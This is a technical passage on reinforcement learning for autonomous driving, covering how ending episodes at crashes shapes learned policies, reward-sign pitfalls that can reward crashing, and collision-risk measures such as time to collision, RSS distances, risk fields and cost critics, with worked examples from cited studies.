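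Sometimes the deadline is part of the task, as when a car must reach its goal within nine seconds. The end of the episode is then a real termination, and the policy needs the remaining time as an input. *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2021) similarly gives the policy both the remaining steps and the remaining cost allowance in tasks that allow a fixed amount of cost per episode.

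The same distinction matters for a cost critic, which estimates future collisions instead of future reward. If an episode reaches its time limit half a second before an impact, it contains no collision, and a learner that treats the limit as a termination records a future cost of zero for a car that is about to crash. Bootstrapping at the limit uses the critic's estimate of future collisions instead of zero.

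### Termination as a safety device

Ending the episode when the car crashes discourages crashes even if the reward function contains no collision penalty, because the policy loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. It also partly solves a problem from the previous section, that a penalty strict enough for a skilled policy can teach a new one to stay parked. A policy early in training collects little reward, so it loses little when the episode ends. As it improves, it has more future reward to lose, so ending the episode discourages crashes more strongly without any change to the reward weights.

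However, the future reward that the car loses by crashing has a low upper limit. With γ = 0.99, the whole future is worth about 100 steps of reward, or ten seconds of driving. Suppose the car could drive 10% faster and earn 1.1 points per step instead of 1, but with a probability p of crashing at each step. The value of driving faster is 1.1 / (0.01 + 0.99p), which exceeds 100 as long as p is below about 0.001. At 33 metres per second, the faster policy would therefore earn more reward even with a crash roughly every 3 km, or every 33 km with γ = 0.999. Termination alone is a weak deterrent by the standards of road safety, so designers who rely on it usually need to add a penalty at the end of the episode.

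Sun and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. They convert a constrained problem with a cost limit C into an unconstrained *early-terminated* problem. The learner keeps a running total of the cost. While the total is at or below C, the episode runs as in the original problem. Once the total exceeds C, the episode moves to an absorbing state, which the car cannot leave, and the learner receives a termination reward r_e.

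The paper's main proposition is that the best policy for the new problem is also the best policy for the constrained one, provided that r_e is low enough. In the proof, a policy that stays within the limit never triggers the termination, so it receives the same total reward in both problems. A policy that exceeds the limit receives its rewards up to that point plus r_e. If an episode can yield at most 300 points and the best safe policy receives 250, then any r_e below −50 makes every unsafe policy worse than the best safe one.

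This proof covers only deterministic problems, in which the same actions always lead to the same result. In traffic, any policy that drives has some chance of crashing, so a low enough r_e no longer guarantees the desired policy. Suppose the cost limit is one crash per thousand episodes. A careful policy crashes exactly that often and earns 250 points per episode before r_e is added, while a hasty policy crashes in 10% of episodes and earns 285. The hasty policy earns 35 points more but crashes in an extra 9.9% of episodes, so the careful policy has the higher average return only if r_e is below about −354. But if r_e is below −250,000, the careful policy's average return is negative, and a parked car does better with a return of zero. The termination reward therefore acts as a weight on collisions, and the designer has to find the right range by experiment.

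Sun and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. When they varied r_e in three simulated navigation tasks, two with a point robot and one with a car, lower values produced more cautious policies with less cost and less reward. In their main experiments they used −10 in the mazes and −1 elsewhere, and they warn that too low a value makes the policy overly conservative.

### What the learner never sees

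Ending episodes early keeps the learner from spending time in states it should never enter. Sun and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots, where an episode normally ends if the robot falls. When they removed that rule, neither of the two algorithms they tried learned to walk. They also proved that, in small deterministic problems where the learner cannot leave forbidden states once it enters them, the worst-case loss of reward during learning shrinks as termination rules out more states.

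The drawback of ending the episode at a crash is that the learner visits few states. In a maze with strips of lava, an agent moving at random covered most of the map when the lava had no effect, but stayed near the start when touching lava ended the episode. Likewise, a car that crashes at the first junction in every episode never reaches the second, so it learns nothing about it.

El Sallab, Abdou and colleagues (2016), in *End-to-End Deep Reinforcement Learning for Lane Keeping Assist*, expected the same effect in a racing simulator. They compared ending the episode when the car left the track, when it fell below 5 km/h after an initial period, in either case, or in neither. They predicted that each added rule would require more episodes, because the car would need more restarts to see the whole track. They feared that without any rule the car would settle into a bad habit and stay stuck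 at or beyond the edge of the track.

To cope with the limited experience, Sun and colleagues added a recurrent network that summarizes the last few steps, which is meant to help the policy handle unfamiliar states. Their learner succeeded in 10 of 10 runs on an easy maze and 8 of 10 on a hard one. Of two standard constrained learners, one succeeded in 4 runs on the easy maze and none on the hard one, and the other in 3 and 1. But the methods also differed in their underlying algorithm and in how they reused past experience, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from early termination.

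In tasks that permitted some cost, the team often set the allowance to zero and ended the episode at the first violation. In the car navigation task, this gave lower cost and higher reward than tracking the actual allowance. The team notes that this approach must fail when the agent starts inside a closed ring of ground that incurs cost, the goal lies outside, and the rules allow one crossing. With a zero allowance, every crossing ends the episode, so the agent never learns what to do beyond the ring. A road car faces a similar problem if crossing a solid line counts as a violation and a broken-down truck blocks its lane.

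### Termination with a probability

A softer rule ends the episode with a probability that depends on how serious the violation is. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, developed this rule for four-legged robots. For each constraint, they calculate

δ = p_max × min(violation / largest recent violation, 1)

where p_max is the highest termination probability the designer allows for that constraint. The "largest recent violation" is a running average of the maximum in each batch of experience, so the signal stays informative as the robot improves. When several constraints apply, the learner uses the highest δ.

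The algorithm multiplies the current reward by 1 − δ and scales all later rewards by the same factor while the simulation continues, so it needs no random draw. For example, a constraint might require a gap of two metres, with p_max = 0.25 and a largest recent shortfall of one metre. Passing at 1.6 metres is a shortfall of 0.4 metres, so δ is 0.1, and future rewards totalling 100 points fall to 90. Passing at 1.9 metres reduces them by only 2.5 points. The learner gets a graded warning before contact, and because the episode continues, it can also learn how to recover.

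Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this in simulation with more than 60 constraints on joints, contacts and posture. They set p_max to 1 for dangerous contacts and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most other constraints. The robot earned an average reward of 683 and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 593 and 8% for a competing constrained method. When every violation ended the episode, the robot earned no reward. According to the team, an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a reward to learn from.

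The strict version was the paper's own adaptation of Sun and colleagues' method, so its failure does not show that the original would fail. The designer also cannot set an acceptable violation rate directly, only p_max, and the rate results from training, as it does with a fixed safety weight. On an obstacle course with the real robot, one version completed 79% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. Another, which treated the walking task as a constraint, completed 91% but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time.

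### Learning from someone who stops the car

A passenger or safety driver may stop a car for reasons that the designer never wrote down. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, treat these interventions as evidence of a hidden cost. In their model, the observer's annoyance builds up over time, and the probability of a stop at any step is

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − accumulated cost))

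where b sets the observer's patience. With b = 5, the probability is 0.7% when no cost has accumulated, 12% at a cost of 3 and 50% at a cost of 5. The learner sees only whether the observer stopped the car. Each step without a stop is also evidence, because it suggests that the recent driving was acceptable, and this lets the learner estimate the cost of individual actions.

The method trains three networks to estimate the costs and uses the lowest estimate, so that the policy does not avoid actions merely because they are unfamiliar. The policy receives the accumulated cost estimate as input. The critic discounts future reward by the estimated probability that the observer lets the drive continue.

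Tennenholtz and colleagues built a driving game in which a car earns reward by overtaking on a five-lane road. In one test, a simulated passenger disliked it when the car collected coins, which were visible to the policy, but the policy was not told to avoid them. Their method scored 8.7, compared with 5.9 for a learner that received a fixed penalty whenever the passenger stopped the car. In another test, five people marked when they would stop the car out of "continual discomfort", and a model fitted to the resulting 512 examples served as the passenger. Their method scored 8.3 and the fixed-penalty learner 7.4, a difference well within the variation between runs, but a version of their method that also subtracted the estimated cost from the reward reached 11.8.

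These scores measure reward, not collisions. Longer drives earn more reward, so a higher score suggests fewer interventions, but it could also come from faster overtaking. The approach is attractive for road cars because safety drivers' interventions could reveal risks that collisions never would. The experiment is too unlike real traffic to show how well this works.

### The hidden collision penalty

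Termination gives the wrong value if the car can recover and keep driving. Honda and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained a one-tenth-scale racing car on a real track. After each collision, a separate controller backed the car away from the wall and the learned policy took over again, but the standard update still treated the collision as the end of the task.

We can work out the size of the error from three cases. Let r be the reward at the crash, including any penalty, and let G be the value of driving after recovery. Let n be the number of recovery steps, during which the car receives no reward.

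- If the car recovered instantly, the value at the crash would be r + γG.
- If recovery takes n steps, the value is r + γ^(n+1) × G.
- If the learner terminates the episode, the value is r.

The difference between the values with instant and real recovery, γG × (1 − γ^n), is the fair price of the lost time. The difference between the values with real recovery and with termination, γ^(n+1) × G, is what Honda and colleagues call the *hidden collision penalty*. It reduces the value of a crash although nobody put it in the reward function. With G = 100 and γ = 0.99, the two amounts are:

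| Recovery time | Price of the lost time | Hidden penalty under termination |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 5 | 94 |
| 20 steps | 18 | 81 |
| 100 steps | 63 | 36 |
| 300 steps | 94 | 5 |

Termination always removes 99 points. A 20-step recovery justifies only 18 of them, and the hidden penalty is largest when recovery is fastest.

*ReBound* corrects the target by treating the collision and the whole recovery as one long step. The learner bootstraps from the value of the state after recovery, discounted by the time that has passed. The method also uses *reward centering*, which subtracts a running estimate of the average reward from each reward to keep the critic's values from growing very large.

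The researchers compared this with two alternatives on three simulated tracks. One terminated the episode at each collision. The other bootstrapped from the state after recovery but counted the recovery as a single step, so the lost time was barely penalized. In testing, an episode ended at the first collision or after 500 steps. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in a collision, with the average return in brackets.

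| Track | Terminate | Recovery as one step | *ReBound* |
|---|---|---|---|
| LabTrack-Sim | 70% (53) | 100% (11) | 3% (140) |
| MoscowRaceway | 87% (136) | 100% (85) | 30% (235) |
| Oschersleben | 73% (162) | 100% (53) | 33% (221) |

The policy that lost almost no return from a crash beyond the written penalty drove too aggressively and crashed in every test. *ReBound* reduces the return after a crash by less than termination does, yet its policies crashed far less often. Honda and colleagues attribute this to the critic. Under termination, the true value falls from about 26 to almost zero just before a collision, and their critic smoothed out this drop exactly where a racing car needs precision. Under *ReBound*, the value falls by only about a third, which agrees with the formula, since the average recovery took 38 steps and 1 − 0.99³⁸ is 0.32. The critic followed this smaller drop more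 closely.

The ablations complicate this explanation, because without reward centering the corrected target gave collision rates of 50%, 97% and 93%, worse than termination on two of the three tracks. Adding centering to the terminating learner lowered its rates to 23%, 73% and 63%, although that policy drove slowly on the first track. The large improvement therefore came from combining the corrected target with centering, and removing the hidden penalty did not reliably reduce crashes by itself. The networks were very small so that they could run on the car, and a larger critic might have represented the cliff better. With a different learning algorithm, the method raised the return on two tracks but lowered it from 257 to 187 on the third.

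On the real track, a loop of about 13 metres, the *ReBound* car averaged 2.0 metres per second when driving continued after collisions, compared with 1.4 for the terminating learner and 0.4 for a conventional controller. When episodes ended at the first collision, its average return was 73, compared with 2 for the terminating learner and 9 for the conventional controller. On a second, 40-metre track, it averaged 20.5 metres per episode after further training, about half a lap, compared with 5.6 for the conventional controller. The returns and distances varied widely between starting positions, and with only one training run per method on each track, luck may explain part of the difference.

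All of this assumes that a collision is harmless. The small car bounced off flexible hoses and was moving again within seconds, but a road car that hits a pedestrian cannot resume its trip after a brief recovery. Termination describes that event better, and the designer may well want the extra 99 points of penalty. The designer should still calculate the total, because a written penalty of 20 becomes 119 under termination but 38 if the car recovers in 20 steps.

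### Crashing to escape a negative reward

Ending the episode at a crash is a loss to the learner when the future reward is positive, but a benefit when it is negative. Suppose a designer subtracts 0.1 points per step to discourage dawdling, the car has 200 steps left, and the collision penalty is 10. Driving on gives −20, while crashing now gives −10 and ends the episode. The learner therefore scores higher by crashing than by driving on or stopping, because a parked car also loses 0.1 per step.

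Discounting can hide the problem. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return over the 200 steps is −8.7, so driving on is slightly better than crashing. With γ = 0.999, it is −18.1, and crashing is again the better option. A team that raises the discount factor to make its policy more far-sighted could therefore teach it to crash.

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tests that expose this kind of error. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until time runs out, or step into a third state that ends the episode. Every step in EarlyTerm+ gives a reward of +1, so the agent should keep the episode going as long as possible. In EarlyTerm−, every step gives −1, so the agent should end it at once.

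Freire and colleagues used the tests on imitation learners, which infer a reward from expert behaviour, including three implementations of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL trains a classifier to tell the expert's actions from the learner's and rewards the learner when its actions are classified as the expert's. Two implementations matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random behaviour on EarlyTerm−, because they prolonged episodes whatever the expert did. The third had the opposite bias and succeeded only on EarlyTerm−. Implementation details therefore determined whether the agent tried to prolong the episode or end it.

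Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, trace the bias to the sign of the reward. If D is the classifier's estimated probability that an action came from the expert, some versions use log(D), which is always negative, and others use −log(1 − D), which is always positive. In simple grid worlds where reaching the goal was the only way to end an episode, the agent trained on the negative reward learned to reach the goal just to end the episode, even when D was fixed at 0.5 and carried no information about the expert. In worlds with other ways to end an episode, such as lava, the negative reward led to worse policies.

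Adding a constant to every reward can remove the incentive to crash. In the driving example, adding 0.1 makes each step worth zero, so a crash at −10 is worse than driving on. But reaching the destination also ends the episode, and too large a bonus for every step rewards the car for never arriving. Jena and colleagues show this for an agent that earns a reward for each expert-like action. The agent can stop just short of the goal and alternate between an expert-like action and a useless one. This gives a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62, which includes almost every value used in practice. Their remedy is a reward that is positive for expert-like actions and negative for others.

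### Ignoring, stopping and removing crashed cars

Simulators with many learning agents must also decide what happens to the crashed car itself. GPUDrive, the simulator that Cornelisse and colleagues used for their 2025 self-play experiments, offers three rules. An appendix to that work describes their effects:

| Rule | After a collision | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | the car drives on and can still reach its goal | agents see a wide range of situations | much useless experience, and penalties can make agents freeze |
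| Stop | the car stays where it crashed | closest to a real collision | other agents must learn to drive around it |
| Remove | the car disappears and its episode ends | simple, and works without a penalty | agents rarely see some situations, and early training needs many restarts |

Freezing is most likely early in training. Suppose an untrained agent that tries to drive reaches its goal in 10% of attempts and collides once in each of the others. With a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision, driving earns 0.10 − 0.675 = −0.575 on average, while standing still earns zero. The critic learns to predict low returns for acceleration, so the policy accelerates less and the agent has fewer chances to discover the goal. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend giving agents enough positive experience early on, which they do by rewarding the policy for keeping its actions varied.

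If the simulator removes crashed agents without a penalty, the same attempts earn an average of 0.10, which is better than standing still. A collision ends the agent's chance of reaching the goal but never produces a negative reward. The first accidental successes then reinforce the actions that led to them. However, most agents disappear within ten steps at the start of training, and the frequent restarts slow the simulation.

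This advice on the three rules comes from experience with the simulator, and the appendix reports no measured comparison. Removing crashed cars may also hurt transfer, because an agent trained where they vanish may behave strangely where they block the road.

The *CaRL* reward ends the episode at a collision but only scales down the progress reward for offences such as speeding. If the scaling factor is 0.7, a step worth 1 point earns 0.7 while the car is speeding, and later rewards are unchanged. In *CaT*, a termination probability of 0.3 would also cut all future reward by 30%, for example from 100 points to 70. Scaling in *CaRL* cannot make the progress reward negative, so an offence never gives the policy an incentive to end the episode.

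### What termination does to the collision count

Whether a crash ends the episode also determines what the summed cost means. If each contact adds a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the average total is the probability of a collision per episode. If the car drives on, the average total is the expected number of contacts per episode. A policy that crashes in 1% of episodes and touches three vehicles each time then has an average cost of 0.03, so a limit on the average cost is no longer a limit on the share of episodes with a crash.

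Discounting also changes what the cost limit means. Sun and colleagues define their limit on the plain sum of costs, while Chane-Sane and colleagues describe the standard constrained problem with a discounted sum. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 10 counts as 0.90 and a crash at step 300 as only 0.05. If all crashes happened at step 300, a policy could crash in 2% of episodes and still meet a discounted limit of 0.001, which appears to allow only 0.1%. A learner can also lower its discounted cost by delaying crashes without preventing any. A team that trains with a discounted cost should check the undiscounted collision rate separately.

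Ending episodes at the first crash also makes the per-episode collision rate hide progress when crashes are frequent. A policy early in training that crashes after 10 steps in every episode has a rate of 100%, and so does a better policy that crashes after 200 steps. At 30 metres per second and 10 steps per second, the first policy has about 33 collisions per kilometre and the second has 1.7. When crashes are rare, doubling the length of the episodes almost doubles the per-episode rate, although the driving has not changed.

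Training and evaluation can treat collisions differently. Cornelisse and colleagues penalize every contact during an episode, but their collision metric counts an agent only once, however many times it touches another agent. Honda and colleagues let the car recover in training but end test episodes at the first collision, because any collision would count as a failure in deployment. Recording the step and distance of the first contact in every episode keeps results comparable even if the team later changes what happens after a crash.

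## Measuring collision risk before contact

A penalty on contact is zero at almost every step, including near misses. If one episode in a thousand ends in a collision and each episode lasts 300 steps, about one step in 300,000 is penalized. The penalty also comes too late for the car to avoid the crash. A car that brakes at 6 m/s² from 30 m/s needs five seconds to stop, so at ten steps per second, the decision that caused a crash may come fifty steps before the penalty.

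*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) gives an example of a near miss that incurs no collision penalty. A car driven by a policy trained on an ordinary driving reward was turning left when it met another car that was also turning left. At one point the two cars were 0.4 seconds from a collision, but they never touched.

A *collision-risk signal* is a number, computed at each step, that measures how close the car is to a collision or how likely one is. The simplest signals need only positions and speeds, while others need a forecast of the traffic, a trained network or a model of how the car handles.

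### Time to collision

For two cars in the same lane, time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed. A gap of 30 metres at a closing speed of 10 m/s gives 3 seconds. The highway car from the first section, 40 metres behind a truck that is 8 m/s slower, has a time to collision of 5 seconds.

Crossing traffic needs a two-dimensional version. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Progress and Safety*, draw a circle around each vehicle and solve for the time t at which the circles touch:

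|Δp + t × Δv| = R₁ + R₂

Here Δp is the relative position, Δv is the relative velocity, and R₁ and R₂ are the radii of the circles representing the cars. Suppose two cars approach a crossing at right angles, each travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from the crossing, and represented by a circle of radius 2.5 metres. Their centres are 42.4 metres apart and closing at 14.1 m/s, so the circles touch after (42.4 − 5) / 14.1 = 2.6 seconds. If the second car is 40 metres from the crossing, the equation has no solution and the time to collision is infinite, although the circles pass within about two metres of each other.

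Abouelazm and colleagues make the estimate more cautious by assuming that both vehicles accelerate towards each other as hard as they can. They then turn the time into a penalty:

penalty = −log₁₀(time to collision / 7 s), kept between 0 and 1

The penalty is 0 when seven or more seconds are left before contact, 0.37 at three seconds, 0.85 at one second and 1 below 0.7 seconds. Because the penalty is logarithmic, it rises fastest when little time is left.

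The ordinary version of time to collision, which assumes constant speeds, fails when cars follow each other closely. Two cars 5 metres apart, both travelling at 30 m/s, have an infinite time to collision. If the leader then brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower responds half a second later at 6 m/s², they collide about 1.3 seconds after the leader began to brake. When the follower starts braking, the time to collision has already fallen to one second, and the follower can no longer avoid contact by braking.

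The same time to collision can also leave very different safety margins. For example, a car might respond after half a second and then brake at 6 m/s². At a closing speed of 10 m/s, a time to collision of three seconds means a gap of 30 metres, and the car needs about 13 metres to remove the speed difference. At 30 m/s, the gap is 90 metres and the car needs all of it. A fixed alarm threshold of three seconds is therefore generous in the first case and barely sufficient in the second.

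Li and Okhrin describe a failure with a cyclist on a two-lane road with congestion in the oncoming lane. The car began 3.2 seconds from the cyclist and moved sideways until their courses no longer crossed, which made the time to collision infinite. A policy trained on the ordinary reward then tried to overtake through a very small side gap. A slight swerve by the cyclist could have caused a collision, but time to collision does not account for a change of course.

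### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a framework that derives minimum distances from a worst case. The car ahead brakes as hard as possible. The following car accelerates throughout its response time ρ and then brakes at a rate it can be relied on to reach. The required gap is the follower's stopping distance minus the leader's, or zero if the result is negative:

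d_min = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / (2b_own) − v_lead² / (2b_lead)

where v and v_lead are the speeds of the two cars, a is the follower's acceleration during the response time, and b_own and b_lead are the two braking rates.

Take both cars at 30 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 6 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s²:

- During the response time, the follower covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 metres and reaches 31 m/s.
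- It then needs 31² / 12 = 80.1 metres to stop.
- The leader stops in 30² / 16 = 56.25 metres.

The required gap is 15.25 + 80.1 − 56.25, or about 39 metres. The two cars 5 metres apart are therefore 34 metres too close, although their time to collision is infinite. The highway car behind the slower truck needs 65 metres and has 40. A designer could use the shortfall divided by the required gap as the risk signal, which is 0.87 for the first pair and 0.39 for the second.

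For a stationary obstacle, the leader's stopping distance is zero and the required gap is 95 metres. For two cars heading towards each other, both stopping distances count and the required gap is 191 metres. Abouelazm and colleagues also apply the same reasoning to lateral speeds and accelerations. Two vehicles moving apart sideways need no extra clearance, but if one drifts towards another that is moving away more slowly, the formula requires a gap.

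The result depends heavily on the assumed values. The required distance rises from 39 metres to 60 with a response time of one second. With the original response time, it falls to 20 metres if the leader can brake only as hard as the follower. A human driving one second behind another car at 30 m/s leaves 30 metres, so the original settings would mark a common following distance as unsafe. RSS gives a warning before the gap starts to close, but it assumes that the car ahead may make a full emergency stop at any moment. In dense traffic, other cars might repeatedly fill the gap if a policy always kept the required distance.

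### Risk fields

A risk field assigns a penalty to every position around another road user, with the highest value at contact. Abouelazm and colleagues use an ellipsoid function, which combines the distances along and across the road:

penalty = [((|d_x| − c_x) / r_x)^P_x + ((|d_y| − c_y) / r_y)^P_y + 1]^(−P)

The distances d_x and d_y are measured between the centres of the two vehicles. The offset c_x is half the sum of their lengths, and c_y is half the sum of their widths, so subtracting the offsets from the distances gives the free space in each direction. The radii r_x and r_y are the desired clearances, and the exponents control the shape.

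With P = 4, P_x = 4 and no free space to the side, the penalty depends only on the gap ahead:

| Gap as a share of the desired clearance | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 1.5 | 0.001 |

The researchers compute two versions of this penalty. The geometric version uses fixed radii of 2 metres lengthwise and 0.5 metres sideways. The dynamic version uses the RSS distances as radii, so the field stretches as speeds rise. For two cars 5 metres apart at 30 m/s, the geometric penalty is nearly 0, while the dynamic penalty, with a radius of 39 metres, is nearly 1. The fixed radii suit the researchers' experiments, where speeds were at most 6 m/s, but would be of little use on a highway.

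The exponents change with the type of encounter. For cars travelling in the same direction, P_x is 4 and P_y is 2, which gives priority to the distance ahead. For oncoming cars and fixed obstacles, P_x is 2 and P_y is 4, because clearance to the side matters more. At intersections, both exponents are 4 in the geometric penalty, and the two-dimensional time to collision replaces the ellipsoid in the dynamic penalty.

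As printed, the formula underestimates collision risk when vehicles are side by side. If two cars 4.5 metres long are exactly level, |d_x| − c_x is −4.5. Dividing by a radius of 2 and raising the result to the fourth power gives about 26, which makes the geometric penalty almost zero even if the doors are nearly touching. An implementation should set negative free space to zero before applying the exponent.

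The complete reward subtracts half the geometric penalty and half the dynamic penalty for the road user that poses the highest risk. Progress, measured as a share of the distance possible at top speed, has a weight of 1. Driving style (speed and lane position) has a weight of 0.25, and comfort has a weight of 0.0625. Breaking a traffic rule subtracts 1. The designer can therefore see without running an experiment that the largest possible risk penalty per step is about as large as the reward for a step at top speed.

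The episode ends when the car crashes, leaves the road or reaches the goal, and only that event is then scored. A crash subtracts 25 to 50 points depending on the car's speed, leaving the road subtracts 50, and reaching the goal adds 25 or 50 depending on how well the car is positioned in its lane. Running out of time has no penalty, so the car can wait for a gap in traffic. In the lightest traffic, adding the risk term lowered the share of episodes with a collision from 35.5% to 19.6%.

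A field can also be learned instead of designed by hand. People compare two traffic scenes and choose the riskier one, and an algorithm fits a risk function R to their choices:

P(A ranked above B) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

If R is 2 for scene A and 1 for scene B, the model predicts that people will choose A 73% of the time. Training this model is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, because no policy acts or receives a reward. The rankings determine only the differences between scores, since adding 10 to every score leaves the predictions unchanged. Before using such a field as a cost function, the designer still has to decide which scores count as safe and how the scores relate to crashes.

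### Collision probability from forecasts

Time to collision assumes that everyone carries on as before, and RSS assumes the worst. A forecasting method instead considers several possible futures and weights them by probability:

P(collision) = sum over forecasts of P(forecast) × P(collision given that forecast)

Suppose a truck in the next lane has an 80% chance of staying there, a 15% chance of merging slowly and a 5% chance of cutting in suddenly. If the car's planned path leads to a collision with probability 0, 0.05 and 0.6 in these cases, the overall collision probability is 0.0075 + 0.03 = 0.0375. A method that used only the most likely forecast would return zero.

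*Intent-Conditioned Diffusion Trajectory Prediction for Proactive Lane-Change Risk Assessment* trains its forecasting network on highD, a dataset of about 110,500 vehicles filmed by drones on German highways. The network receives three seconds of motion for a vehicle and up to eight neighbours, and predicts the next five seconds under different assumed intentions. The same computation produces a lane-change risk index.

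Techno-Science, a news site, reports on a driving system trained in simulation with forecasts of this kind. Its forecasting module, trained on 2,325 highD trajectories, predicts several plausible movements for nearby vehicles and passes them to the driving policy. The policy collided in 0.1% of cases in the reference scenario, compared with 0.7% to 2.7% for four other learning methods. In emergency braking, the rate was 1.0%, compared with about 24% for two competitors. With traffic 50% denser, it was 0.3%, compared with 1.8%, and the car drove faster on average.

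These figures are some evidence that forecasts help, but they do not measure the value of a separate risk signal. The policy received the forecasts as input, and they were also used to discourage unrealistic actions during training, so either use could explain the improvement. The result also depends on how the simulated traffic behaves. *Knowledge-Data-Dual-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Vehicle Control in Mixed Traffic* (2026) simulates the surrounding cars with two standard formulas, one for following and one for changing lanes, fitted to the highD recordings of highway traffic. Cars that obey formulas are probably easier to forecast than human drivers. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few of the manoeuvres that cause crashes, so a forecaster may give those manoeuvres too little weight.

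Li and Okhrin compute a collision probability for each step of the car's planned path. For every nearby vehicle, a network predicts an average position and the uncertainty around it. For pedestrians and cyclists, the method adds random noise to their recorded future paths, so the training signal uses information that a real car would not have.

The calculation has two stages. The first checks whether the rectangle of the car overlaps the predicted rectangle of the other road user. If not, the probability is zero. If they overlap, the second stage measures the distance D between the two centres in units of the forecast's uncertainty (the Mahalanobis distance) and converts it:

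P = e^(−D²/2)

The probability is 1 at D = 0, 0.61 at D = 1 and 0.14 at D = 2. The method takes much less computation than simulating thousands of possible futures, but the result is better described as a proximity score than a probability. If the predicted rectangles are ten centimetres apart, the score is zero even when the forecast could be wrong by metres. If they overlap, greater uncertainty raises the score. With the centres two metres apart, an uncertainty of one metre gives 0.14 and an uncertainty of ten metres gives 0.98, although spreading the possible positions over such a large area would make contact at that moment less likely.

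The policy chooses how far ahead its planned path extends, up to two seconds. In principle, it could lower its measured risk by planning less far ahead, though a shorter plan also earns less reward.

### Adding severity to probability

A collision at walking speed and one at highway speed can be equally likely, so Li and Okhrin multiply the probability by an estimate of harm. Harm depends mainly on how abruptly the crash changes each party's speed. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

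Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed

where m_A and m_B are the masses and the relative speed takes the directions of travel into account. An S-shaped curve fitted to accident data then turns Δv into a harm score between 0 and 1.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 m/s hits a cyclist travelling in the same direction at 5 m/s, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg. The cyclist's speed changes by 4.7 m/s and the car's by 0.3 m/s, so the cyclist suffers almost all the harm. This formula uses relative speed, unlike the speed-scaled penalty in the first section, so brushing a truck that moves at nearly the same speed as the car counts as far less serious than hitting a wall.

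The risk to each road user is the highest product of probability and harm along the planned path. Li and Okhrin combine these risks in a weighted sum of three terms:

- the average risk across everyone involved
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
- the worst possible harm to anyone, raised to a power of at least 1, regardless of its probability

They call the version with all three terms the ethical mode. A selfish mode counts only the risk to the car itself.

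The second term can favor raising one party's risk even when nobody else's falls. Suppose the risk is 0.02 for the car and 0.10 for a cyclist. The average is 0.06 and the difference is 0.08, which sum to 0.14 with equal weights. If the car takes a path that raises its own risk to 0.10 without helping the cyclist, the average rises to 0.10 and the difference drops to zero, so the sum falls to 0.10. A designer who wants to share risk fairly therefore has to give the average enough weight to prevent this.

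### A critic that learns the probability of a crash

A cost critic needs no forecast of other drivers, because it learns from what happened after similar situations. Its target has the same form as the reward critic's:

target = cost now + (1 − done) × γ_c × next estimate

If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, and the cost discount γ_c is 1, the critic estimates the probability of a collision in the rest of the episode. Suppose a car following a truck too closely has a 10% chance of hitting it in the next step and otherwise reaches a state with an estimate of 0.02. The new estimate for the car's current state is 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.118. Repeated updates carry this information back to earlier states, including states that look harmless but often lead to collisions.

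A discount below 1 makes later crashes count for less, so the estimate is no longer a probability. If a graded risk score replaces the contact flag, the estimate measures accumulated exposure to risk. For example, twenty steps with a risk score of 0.1 each add up to 2 before discounting.

The estimate also applies only to the current policy. A state can have a low crash probability because the current policy brakes well there, but be dangerous for an earlier version. To check the critic, a team can collect states with estimates near 5% and count how many led to a crash. If the share is far from 5%, the critic is badly calibrated.

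Such a critic is hard to train because crashes are rare. Suppose one episode in a thousand ends in a crash, and that crash was practically certain for the last 50 steps of the episode. Then 50 of 300,000 steps have a high target, and a critic that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 0.00017.

Li and Okhrin encountered this with their risk score, which was close to zero at most steps and occasionally jumped. Their learner stores past steps in a memory and trains on samples from it (*experience replay*), so they made it draw the informative steps more often. Each step has a priority based on how far the reward critic and the cost critic missed their targets:

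priority = w_r × |reward error| + w_c × |cost error|

The weights sum to 1, and the larger error gets the larger weight, within limits. A step with a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 0.4 has weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and a priority of 0.34. If its cost error were only 0.01, its priority would be about 0.085. If the learner samples in proportion to priority, it draws the riskier step four times as often as the other. A correction factor then reduces the influence of frequently sampled steps, so that the critics do not overestimate how common danger is.

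The team trained for 1.5 million steps on 1,300 real scenes from the Waymo dataset and tested on 75 others. The table gives the average risk scores, with the cost limit set to 0.6 where one applied.

| Training | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Ethical cost subtracted from the reward | 0.045 | 0.158 |
| Ethical cost limit, ordinary replay | 0.049 | 0.165 |
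| Selfish cost limit, prioritized replay | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost limit, prioritized replay | 0.029 | 0.071 |

Prioritized replay more than halved the risk to others under the ethical cost limit. Li and Okhrin also conclude that protecting others makes the car itself safer. Their results support this at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the risk to the car was lower with the selfish version (0.025 compared with 0.031).

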